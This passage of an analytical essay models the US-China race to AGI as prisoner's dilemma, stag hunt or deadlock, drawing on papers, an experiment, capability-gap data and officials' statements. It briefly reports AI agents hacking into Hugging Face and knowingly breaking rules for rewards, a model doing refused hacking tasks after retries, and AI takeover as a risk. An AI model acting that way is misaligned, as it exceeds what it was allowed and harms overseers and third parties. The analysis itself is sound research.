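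A slow response weakens the threat. Suppose p is 0.75, so the average wait for AGI is four years. If the rival starts racing one year after the cheater does, the cheater gains 4.5 and loses 8. If the rival takes two years, the gain is about 7.9, and restraint barely holds. If it takes three years, the gain is 10.4, and restraint fails. The rival therefore has to notice a breach and act on it quickly compared with the time left before AGI.

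The model also keeps p, the yearly chance of AGI, constant, although it may rise as research advances. If both governments could foresee the year in which p would become too high for restraint to last, that year would act like the known last round of a repeated game. Expecting a race then, each would want to start racing the year before, and by the same reasoning the year before that. Uncertainty about the date weakens this incentive, so a reliable forecast of AGI could make restraint harder to sustain.

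In this model, racing changes who builds AGI first but not when it arrives. In reality, mutual restraint would probably delay AGI. In the example with C above D, that delay would help an agreement last, because the countries would have more good years to lose by cheating. Racing would bring AGI closer, making a new agreement harder to sustain because the countries would have less time to benefit from it.

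### Deploying an AI known to be unsafe

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) studies the end of the race, when a country could deploy AGI now or do more safety research first. In standard finance theory, an investor should often wait if an investment can't be undone and its outcome is very uncertain. The paper starts from the puzzle that the United States and China are instead speeding up their investment in AI, despite warnings of catastrophe.

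Tan's explanation is a *preemption game*, in which each player fears that the other will move first. The game ends as soon as either country deploys AGI. Four quantities describe the payoffs, apart from the cost of deployment, I:

- V is the value of a safe AGI.
- π is the probability that the AGI is safe. It rises with the time spent on safety research.
- s is the follower's share of the value, which Tan expects to be close to zero.
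- H is the harm to each country if the AGI is unsafe.

The country that deploys first expects a payoff of (1 − s)πV − (1 − π)H − I, and the other expects sπV − (1 − π)H. The harm term is the same in both, so it cancels when a country compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2s)πV > I, however large the harm.

Suppose V = 100, π = 0.6, s = 0, H = 200 and I = 5. The leader expects 60 − 80 − 5 = −25, and the follower expects −80. A country that thinks its rival is about to deploy should therefore go first, even though it expects a loss from going first. If H were 2,000, the leader would expect −745 and the follower −800, so going first would still be better by 55.

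In the example, a country would rather lead than follow once V is above 8.3, but deployment is worth more than zero only if V is above about 142. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Anywhere in this range, fear of the rival can cause a country to deploy an AGI that it expects to do more harm than good.

Waiting to deploy could greatly reduce the risk. In Tan's formula, doubling the time spent on safety research squares the remaining risk, so a 40% chance of ruin would fall to 16%. Deployment would then be worth 47 instead of −25. But a country that expects its rival to deploy tomorrow can't count on having that time.

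The danger can even make a country hurry. If it thinks its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe but its rival's has only a 50% chance, following is worth −100, and the advantage of leading rises from 55 to 75. If H were 400, the advantage would be 95. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium". He thinks it helps explain why the heads of some AI companies say they must stay ahead of less careful competitors.

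For the same reason, Tan doubts that a "warning shot", meaning an AI disaster short of extinction, would slow the race. It might convince both governments that H is larger than they had thought, but H doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. A disaster would help only if it led them to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing to penalties.

### Does shared ruin fail as a deterrent?

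Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. If a country refrains from a nuclear first strike and the peace holds, it suffers no harm, so its payoff from waiting is roughly zero. The worse a nuclear war would be, the more the country would need to gain from a first strike to justify one. With AGI, a country that waits can still be destroyed in a disaster its rival causes. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes the same argument for general readers, calling mutually assured destruction "merely a baseline condition" of the AGI race.

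This comparison isn't quite fair, because it assumes that nobody attacks if a country waits in the nuclear case, but that the rival deploys if it waits in the AGI case. If a country were certain that its rival was about to launch a nuclear attack, fear of nuclear war wouldn't be much of a reason to wait either. And if neither country deploys AGI, both avoid the disaster.

Including that last possibility changes the game. With the first set of numbers, R is 0 because neither country deploys, T is −25 and S is −80. If both deploy at once and have equal chances of getting the prize, P is −55. This is the ranking of a stag hunt. The suicide region is by definition the range where racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, so a prisoner's dilemma can't occur there. If H were 100 instead of 200, T would be 15 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, but deployment would no longer be suicidal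 in Tan's sense.

Tan has therefore shown how fear can ruin a stag hunt, not that rational countries must race. The same cancellation appears in RAND's one-shot model, but greater danger also makes mutual restraint more attractive there, relative to racing alone. A warning shot could therefore help, if each government could also see that the other was holding back.

The AI race still differs from the nuclear case. As Ash argued, a country that holds back while its rival builds superintelligence may have no way to retaliate, and Tan is right that shared danger doesn't give it one.

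Tan's remedies aim to change the payoffs. One would make a country pay an extra penalty if it deploys an unsafe AGI, perhaps by posting collateral in advance. When the follower gets nothing, the penalty must be as large as the whole harm, H, to make Tan's two thresholds equal. (His printed formula gives zero in this case, which looks like a slip.) The two governments seem unlikely to post that much collateral, and a global catastrophe would probably leave no one able to collect it.

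Sharing the benefits is more promising, but the shares would have to be nearly equal. In the example, a country would stop wanting to go first only if the follower's share were above about 46%. Tan also recommends verification, which would let a country take its time if it had proof that its rival was years from AGI. But Tan warns that proof that a rival was almost ready could cause the country behind to deploy an unsafe system in desperation.

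### An experiment with human players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a repeated race for money. Each participant represented a company and played against one other person. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

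Unsafe choices also had higher payoffs in each round. A player got 2.4 for choosing Unsafe alone (T), 2 if both chose Unsafe (P), 1 if both chose Safe (R) and 0.6 for choosing Safe alone (S). This order made a single round a deadlock.

At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. A winner who had chosen Unsafe every time faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group, and one who had chosen it half the time faced half that risk. Losers faced no risk of a setback.

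Over an average race, two players who always chose Safe would expect 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 each. Two who always chose Unsafe would each get 50 + 9 × 2 = 68 before any setback. Multiplying 68 by the chance of avoiding a setback gives 59 when the maximum risk is about 13.2%. Above that level, the accumulated risk turns a deadlock into a social dilemma, because two safe players do better than two unsafe ones even though Unsafe still has the higher payoff in every round.

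As the risk rises further, the game changes again. This table compares a player who always chooses Unsafe with one who always chooses Safe:

| Payoff over an average race | 10% risk | 30% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T (always Unsafe against Safe) | 109.4 | 85.1 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| R (both always Safe) | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| P (both always Unsafe) | 61.2 | 47.6 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
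| S (always Safe against Unsafe) | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Game | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| Unsafe choices after round one | 64% | Not tested | 56% | 56% |

People played about as safely at 60% as at 90%. The difference was negligible, at about 0.03 standard deviations, although Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting any data that people would play more safely at 90%. A player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, also didn't predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

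The 10% group chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation. However, the researchers added this group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant in an analysis that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

People may have taken so many risks, even though the maximum risk was 90%, because they didn't have to choose Unsafe every time. Against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback. That would be worth about 99, compared with 59 from mutual safety. If a narrow lead wins the whole prize, small breaches can tempt players who wouldn't find all-out racing worthwhile.

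### Did falling behind make players reckless?

The experiment's title refers to a pattern that Fernández Domingos and Han looked for after their original predictions failed. In their fullest analysis, each extra step ahead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.048), and it weakens to p = 0.113 if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. The estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe. After other rounds, the estimated effect was close to zero or reversed.

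There is better evidence that players responded to each other. In the same analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. This resembles tit for tat, but part of the link may arise because some pairs were more reckless than others throughout. In another analysis that allowed for this, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.057).

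None of this shows how governments would behave. The participants were individuals playing strangers for a few pounds, with no advisers, voters or armed forces. They couldn't negotiate or sign an agreement. Most importantly, a setback hurt only the winner, so falling behind was a way to stay safe. But in Tan's game, the country that falls behind suffers the same disaster as the leader, so the experiment can't test his claim that the threat of shared disaster fails to deter.

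### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with AI language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People's strategies also varied more than those of any single model.

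A language model can choose a move without understanding the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. They didn't report the same test for the larger models, so it isn't clear how much of those models' behaviour was strategic.

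Telling a model to act as a very risk-tolerant executive rather than a very cautious one raised its share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Researchers could probably make a simulated government hawkish or cautious in the same way, so its choices would reflect how they described it more than how Washington or Beijing would act.

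## How well are the prize and the danger known?

Most of the numbers in these models are assumptions. Researchers have measured fairly well how far Chinese AI trails American AI, and they have asked experts about the probability of disaster. The other numbers, which are what a lead is worth, how much danger racing adds, and how the harm of disaster compares with the value of victory, come from argument.

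### How far ahead is the United States?

On most broad tests, the best Chinese models do about as well as the best American models did four to eight months earlier. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind.

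Many of the best Chinese models are *open-weight*, meaning anyone can download and run them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. For hacking alone, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older.

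Measuring a gap in months can make a difference in ability look small. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports amounts to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Some reports put the two countries almost level. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, had beaten the leading American models at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Caixin Global (2026) cited a Stanford University finding that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart.

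Easy tests make models look equal. In El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), seven American and Chinese models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of the sites worked perfectly. Harder tests still separate the models. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the US models on offensive hacking. This result is uncertain because CAISI based its estimate of hacking ability on a single set of 41 tasks.

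By late November 2026 the gap between American and Chinese models seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months and suggests it could reach nine. The United States had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, and American companies had made their models harder to copy.

### What would happen to the lead in a slowdown?

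China would probably be further behind if it couldn't learn from American models. Its developers have much less computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as two leading Chinese developers combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). One way to make up for this is *distillation*, training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. The article puts China three to six months behind and quotes an estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation.

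ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. It counts every advantage of following closely behind, including using methods that American labs have already shown to work. It puts China six to seven months behind with these advantages and 13 to 14 months behind without them.

Today's gap may therefore be a poor guide to policy. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it matters more what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk gives an example. Suppose China gains six months by following American labs closely, and those labs start holding each new model back for an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change.

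This could change which game the two countries are playing. In RAND's example, a country that raced alone finished first 70% of the time, and the race was a stag hunt only if the danger was above 12. If a lone racer finished first only 55% of the time, because it had less to copy, the danger would only have to be above 3. The argument applies only to China racing while the United States holds back, since the United States has no leader to follow.

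### What is a lead of a few months worth?

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could decide the race depends on AI speeding up AI research. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he suggests that AI rapidly improving itself could go from roughly as capable as people to far more capable in a few months.

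In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI would let one side dominate the other. They imagine AI improving through numbered levels. Dominating a rival may require a large gap, such as level 30 against level 15, whereas supporters of racing seem to assume that reaching some level N would be enough to dominate everyone below it, including a rival at level N − 1.

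A country that is six months ahead leads by half a level if each level of capability takes a year to reach, but by 26 levels if AI speeds up research so much that each takes a week. The dispute over first-mover advantage therefore depends largely on how fast AI will improve itself, and measuring today's gap can't settle it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a country could build a large lead. Catching up is easier than pushing ahead, and a follower can steal advances it can't copy. On a five-level scale of computer security, only the top level would keep out the most capable governments, and AI companies are at about level two or three. A rival that feared defeat could also sabotage the leader's project. And if AI did improve itself very quickly, its makers would be more likely to lose control of it, in which case no country would have the advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum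 don't consider these arguments conclusive, since companies might, for example, use AI to improve their security.

So far, leads in AI have been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the United States has about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion, but hasn't gained a lasting lead in capability. This is good evidence that money and chips aren't enough to keep a rival behind, but weaker evidence about a future in which AI does most of the research.

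A country can also benefit from AI that somebody else built first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who looked at the history of other general-purpose technologies and thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. In business, a slightly older model is often good enough. El Financiero reports that Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. For uses like this, finishing second is worth nearly as much as finishing first (B is close to A), though such cases are weak evidence about the military part of the prize.

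Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts as payoffs, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which T is 4, R is 3, P is 2 and S is 0. They lower P to 1 to account for the dangers of racing, and T to 3 to account for their doubts about domination. T now equals R, which puts the game on the boundary between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. The numbers only rank the outcomes, so a slightly more hopeful view of the prize would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again. The two authors lower only P to account for the danger, though a country that races alone faces danger too. Lowering T further for that reason would make the game a stag hunt.

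### How likely is disaster?

The research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 2,700 AI researchers in 2023. According to Roussel and colleagues, the median forecast for human extinction tends to be around 5%, but between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If 51% answer 10% or more, the median is at least 10%, so the wording of the question was enough to move the median answer from below the 10% boundary in the LessWrong model to on or above it.

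Other questions in the survey sound similar but don't ask about disaster itself. Rendall and colleagues report that 40% of the researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, but an AI system could seek power and fail to get it.

Roussel and colleagues used this survey to justify the 15% risk in their model, but they didn't calculate the figure from it. They reasoned that loss of control could be catastrophic without killing everyone, so the risk should be higher than the 5% for extinction. They also cited an earlier survey that gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes, and chose a number in between. But many "bad" outcomes would be much milder than the disaster in their model, and the share of researchers who see at least a 10% risk doesn't measure how large the risk is.

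A more basic problem is that the researchers were forecasting the future they expected, which might include a race, precautions or both, while the model requires separate figures for the danger from racing and the danger from holding back. Roussel and colleagues set the danger from holding back at zero.

The choice between 5% and 15% can change which game fits the race. In the earlier example of two level countries with a C of 4, the 15% risk made the race a stag hunt, but a 5% risk would make it a prisoner's dilemma. The boundary is at about 7.8%, assuming that racing improves a country's chances by the same amount in each case.

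Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts of this kind are very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define superintelligence if nobody can yet conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of its probability.

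The heads of AI companies don't agree either. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have given probabilities of 10% or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have criticised this way of describing the risk, though neither says the risk is zero.

People may also mean different things by disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five dangers: AI that takes over against its makers' wishes, people using obedient AI to dominate the world, a preventive war, a series of smaller shocks that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. If each had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Learning to make AI obedient would remove only the first and leave about 11%. But these dangers don't all belong in the same place in a payoff table, because a dictator who used AI to dominate the world would count that as a win.

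A moratorium between the two countries would also leave some danger. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and they expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If a moratorium left a 5% chance of disaster, R in the LessWrong model would fall from 0 to −0.45, and the boundary between the two games would rise from 10% to 14.5%.

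### How much danger does speed add?

Whether a slowdown is a stag hunt can depend on how much extra care would reduce the danger, which no survey or experiment has measured.

The main argument that speed is dangerous is that it leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the pace of progress, each generation of AI is the newest for half as long, so researchers have half as long to learn from it before a more powerful one replaces it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping when a test goes badly. Competition can also take resources away from safety. They cite a 2024 press report that OpenAI had broken a promise to give one of its safety teams 20% of its computing power.

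Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may eventually need them as assistants, so slowing AI down would slow safety research too. This objection is serious for technical problems but weaker for problems that require a law or a treaty, because better AI doesn't make legislatures and diplomats work much faster.

Aschenbrenner argues that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. But a country six months ahead can pause for at most six months before its rival catches up, unless the pause also slows the rival.

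Events in 2026 provided concrete evidence of the danger. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on the incident by OpenAI and METR, which evaluates AI systems, as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. El Financiero reports that after a series of incidents, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed some kind of slowdown. These companies had strong commercial reasons to keep going, so their support suggests they think a slower pace would help.

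But the incidents don't show how much a slower pace would help, because no similar company was developing the same systems more slowly for comparison. When a developer pauses after an accident, outsiders can count the weeks it loses but not the accidents it avoids. A company may also back a slowdown partly because it would restrain competitors.

Speed is also easily confused with openness. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks but did them after a few more attempts, and a company can't withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use after release. A developer could release open weights after years of careful work, or keep a rushed model closed.

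### How bad is disaster compared with victory?

In the LessWrong model, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when the chance of disaster passes 1% if disaster is 99 times as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 50% if it is equally bad. Someone who thinks disaster has a 15% chance would therefore see a stag hunt at the first two ratios and a prisoner's dilemma at the third.

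This ratio depends on what a person cares about, so evidence can't settle it in the way it might settle a probability. A philosopher may count everyone who would ever have lived, while political leaders are more likely to think about their own country, their hold on power and the next few years. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face an election every four years, which can reward policies that harm the country in the long run.

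The ratio could be lower for a leader who would lose his office and perhaps his life if defeated, because human extinction may not seem much worse to him personally. Leaders may also discount a disaster that has never happened. Rendall and colleagues fear that early success in controlling AI could make governments complacent, as they think the long absence of nuclear war has done.

Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar thinking could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. The warning is plausible, but the slogan compares disaster with defeat, and fear of defeat gives a government no reason to break a moratorium that its rival is keeping.

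The behaviour of AI companies doesn't reveal the ratio either. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and builds advanced AI anyway may think winning is worth the risk, or may expect others to build it if they don't.

### Which disagreements change the game?

The table below starts from one set of assumptions and changes them one row at a time. At first, victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9, and any race carries a 15% risk of disaster. If both countries keep a moratorium, nobody builds superintelligence and there is no risk. If both keep a slowdown, one of them builds it and the risk is 10%. A country that breaks a moratorium is certain to finish first, and one that breaks a slowdown finishes first 70% of the time.

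| Change in assumptions | Moratorium | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| A race carries a 5% risk, and a slowdown 3.3% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Disaster is only as bad as victory is good | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Disaster is 99 times as bad as victory is good | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| The risk is 30% if both countries race | Harmony | Harmony |
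| A slowdown lowers the risk only to 14% | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Defeat is worth −5 | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A country that breaks a slowdown finishes first 90% of the time | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
| One country is ahead and would win a mutual race 90% of the time | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The American lead is the best-measured quantity, but it makes no difference to the game in this table. Under a moratorium, a country that cheats is the only one building, so it wins whether it started ahead or behind. Under a slowdown, whether the lead matters depends on where the danger comes from. The table assumes that one country racing endangers both, whoever finishes first. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a careful winner is always safe, so a big enough lead can put the two countries in different games. But nobody has shown how to translate a lead of six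 or seven months into a probability of winning.

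## What do Washington and Beijing appear to prefer?

Researchers choose the payoffs in the models, but governments act on their own view of the payoffs. A president who thinks AI is nearly harmless will act on that belief even if most researchers disagree. Neither government has published a ranking of the four outcomes, so outsiders have to infer one from what officials say and do. Both governments clearly prefer racing to holding back alone, but it is much harder to tell where either ranks mutual restraint.

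### Why racing doesn't reveal the game

A mutual race could arise in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock or a stag hunt without trust, so observing one provides very little evidence of which of these games the countries are playing.

Suppose an observer initially considers a stag hunt, a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock equally likely, and expects countries in a stag hunt to race 80% of the time. After seeing a race, the observer should lower the probability of a stag hunt only from 33% to 29%. The probabilities of a prisoner's dilemma and deadlock each rise to 36%, so the race doesn't help distinguish between them.

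A government's efforts to slow its rival also don't help identify which game fits its preferences. In all five basic games, a country does better if its rival holds back, whatever the country itself does. Restricting a rival's supply of chips can therefore make sense in any of them. So can calling for joint restraint, which requires no sacrifice and might persuade the rival to slow down.

A vow never to slow down is more informative. A government with stag hunt payoffs has good reason not to make one, because it encourages the rival to race. A leader who makes the vow anyway probably either has different payoffs or is talking to voters without thinking about the rival.

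The reasons officials give are also useful evidence, because a reason often bears on only one comparison between outcomes. An official who says the rival would cheat fears holding back alone (S) and might welcome a deal that made cheating impossible. An official who says his country is winning has a reason to prefer a mutual race (P) to mutual restraint (R), even if nobody could cheat.

### The United States

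Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins" and that regulation could let China overtake America. On 26 September 2026, just after a summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes his reason for not sharing more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

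If Trump means what he said, he would reject even a slowdown that China was certain to stick to, because he expects to win the race. He put the American lead at a year or more. Most broad tests show a lead of four to eight months, but his preferences depend on his own estimate.

Trump also seems to see little danger. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reports that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), he called such fears a conspiracy to give China an advantage.

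In the LessWrong model, a country with a large lead and little fear of disaster is in deadlock, meaning that it prefers a mutual race to a moratorium. Suppose Washington puts the chance of disaster in a mutual race at 5%, and its chance of winning if there is no disaster at 90%. If victory is worth 1, defeat −1 and disaster −9, a mutual race is worth 0.95 × (0.9 − 0.1) − 0.05 × 9 = 0.31, compared with 0 for a moratorium and 0.50 for racing alone. Two evenly matched countries that also put the chance of disaster at 5% would be in a prisoner's dilemma. With its 90% chance of winning, Washington would stay in deadlock until it put the chance of disaster above about 8.2%.

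Trump's adviser David Sacks gives a different reason for racing. He said in September that China had "already rejected" a slowdown, and that nobody could check whether it was keeping a promise: "we don't have trust and we can't verify". His fear is that the US would hold back alone, which fits a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt without trust at least as well as it fits deadlock. A convincing method of inspection would remove that fear. His claim that China refused is hard to assess, because the Associated Press doesn't quote him on what Washington had offered.

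In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US treasury secretary Scott Bessent says that American companies must stay ahead to protect the country from dangerous Chinese models, which he says attackers are already using. A government with this fear would race if its rival raced, but might hold back if the rival held back.

American policy on chips is mixed. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. But the administration still allows China to buy Nvidia's H200, and Trump has suggested that it could sell China the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The government seems to want to keep its lead and also earn money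 from its rival. If it believed one final sprint would decide the contest, it probably wouldn't sell China any useful chips.

Some officials describe a more modest aim than total victory. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in early December that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026). A government that wanted only this would gain less from racing alone than one that wanted dominance. Colby was talking about China policy in general, though, not about AI.

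The heads of the leading AI companies want something closer to mutual restraint. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in September that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed his call for a slower pace. Amodei told CBS that the long-term aim would be a joint speed limit on AI progress, though he thought it would be very difficult to agree on one. For now, he also wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chips, to slow China down and stay ahead.

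The government clearly prefers racing to holding back alone, since none of these officials proposes to stop first. It probably also prefers racing alone to mutual restraint. Whether it prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint is less certain, because the evidence is mostly Trump's remarks, and he has said other things since. In November he opposed global rules that might stifle AI but also said AI had harmful elements that needed careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

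### China

Chinese leaders speak more warmly about cooperation. Xi mentioned the risk of "loss of control" in July, and in September he proposed that the two countries guard together against AI misuse. In November he told Trump that they should coordinate to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). None of these remarks commits China to developing AI more slowly, and a country that is behind would have reason to make them in any of the games.

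Beijing's apparent lack of urgency offers more evidence about its preferences. Chan attributes the belief that runaway AI progress is far off to China's limited computing power and its companies' slower progress. Policymakers have concentrated on building secure supply chains and getting businesses to use AI. They worry most about political and social risks, such as chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan or help to start a mass movement against the Communist Party. If Beijing sees little chance of disaster, it has little reason to give up the benefits of faster development, even if Washington does.

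Limited computing power also makes China's conduct hard to interpret. Holding back is a choice in these games, so a country that develops AI slowly only because it lacks chips isn't holding back. Yet Bessent says China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build up its own chip industry. If Beijing thought the next year or two would decide the contest, it would probably buy every chip it could get. The low orders fit Chan's account of a government preparing for a long contest, but Chinese buyers may instead be wary of a supply that Washington could cut off.

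Beijing seems to be taking large-scale dangers more seriously. Chan notes that Chinese state media widely covered the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, and that a senior official at the country's internet regulator has warned of "extreme loss of control". Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, published his own warning in September, but he was mainly worried about people using American models to attack China's infrastructure. Fear of a hostile power's AI gives Beijing a reason not to fall behind, even if fear of losing control is a reason not to race.

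China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei's essay by complaining of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". These objections don't necessarily mean that Beijing would reject a slowdown on equal terms, because Amodei also asked for restrictions on China's chips in it.

Yuyuantantian, an account linked to Chinese state media, said that serious talks could take place only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. A country with stag hunt payoffs might ask for this as reassurance, but a country in a prisoner's dilemma might also ask for it, hoping that its rival would slow down first.

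Chinese experts disagree among themselves. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount", according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. He would restrict only systems that could go beyond their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, Gao's approach may be hard to carry out, because regulators would be unable to identify the dangerous systems in time to restrict them.

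Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to the United States, told a defence conference in Beijing that there was "a need, a growing need, for cooperation" on AI. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for such cooperation promising. Asia Times (2026) reported in July that other Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. Trump similarly said that China wanted to stop American progress because China was behind.

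In *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?* (2025), Sheng, a researcher at the University of Hong Kong, calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. He first describes each country pursuing its own interest by developing AI quickly and neglecting its governance. He then describes a second dilemma, in which both countries may see that cooperation would benefit everyone but distrust prevents it. This sounds more like a stag hunt, because in a prisoner's dilemma each country would race even if it trusted the other completely. Sheng's remedy, a standing dialogue that builds understanding through small steps, also suits a stag hunt better.

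The table gives the most likely answers for a general slowdown in advanced AI:

| Comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Race if the rival races?** | Yes (firm) | Yes (fairly firm) |
| **Race if the rival holds back?** | Yes (fairly firm) | Probably (weak) |
| **Prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint?** | Probably (weak) | Unclear |
| **Ranking, best to worst** | T, P, R, S | T, then R and P in either order, then S |
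| **Game** | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma or deadlock |

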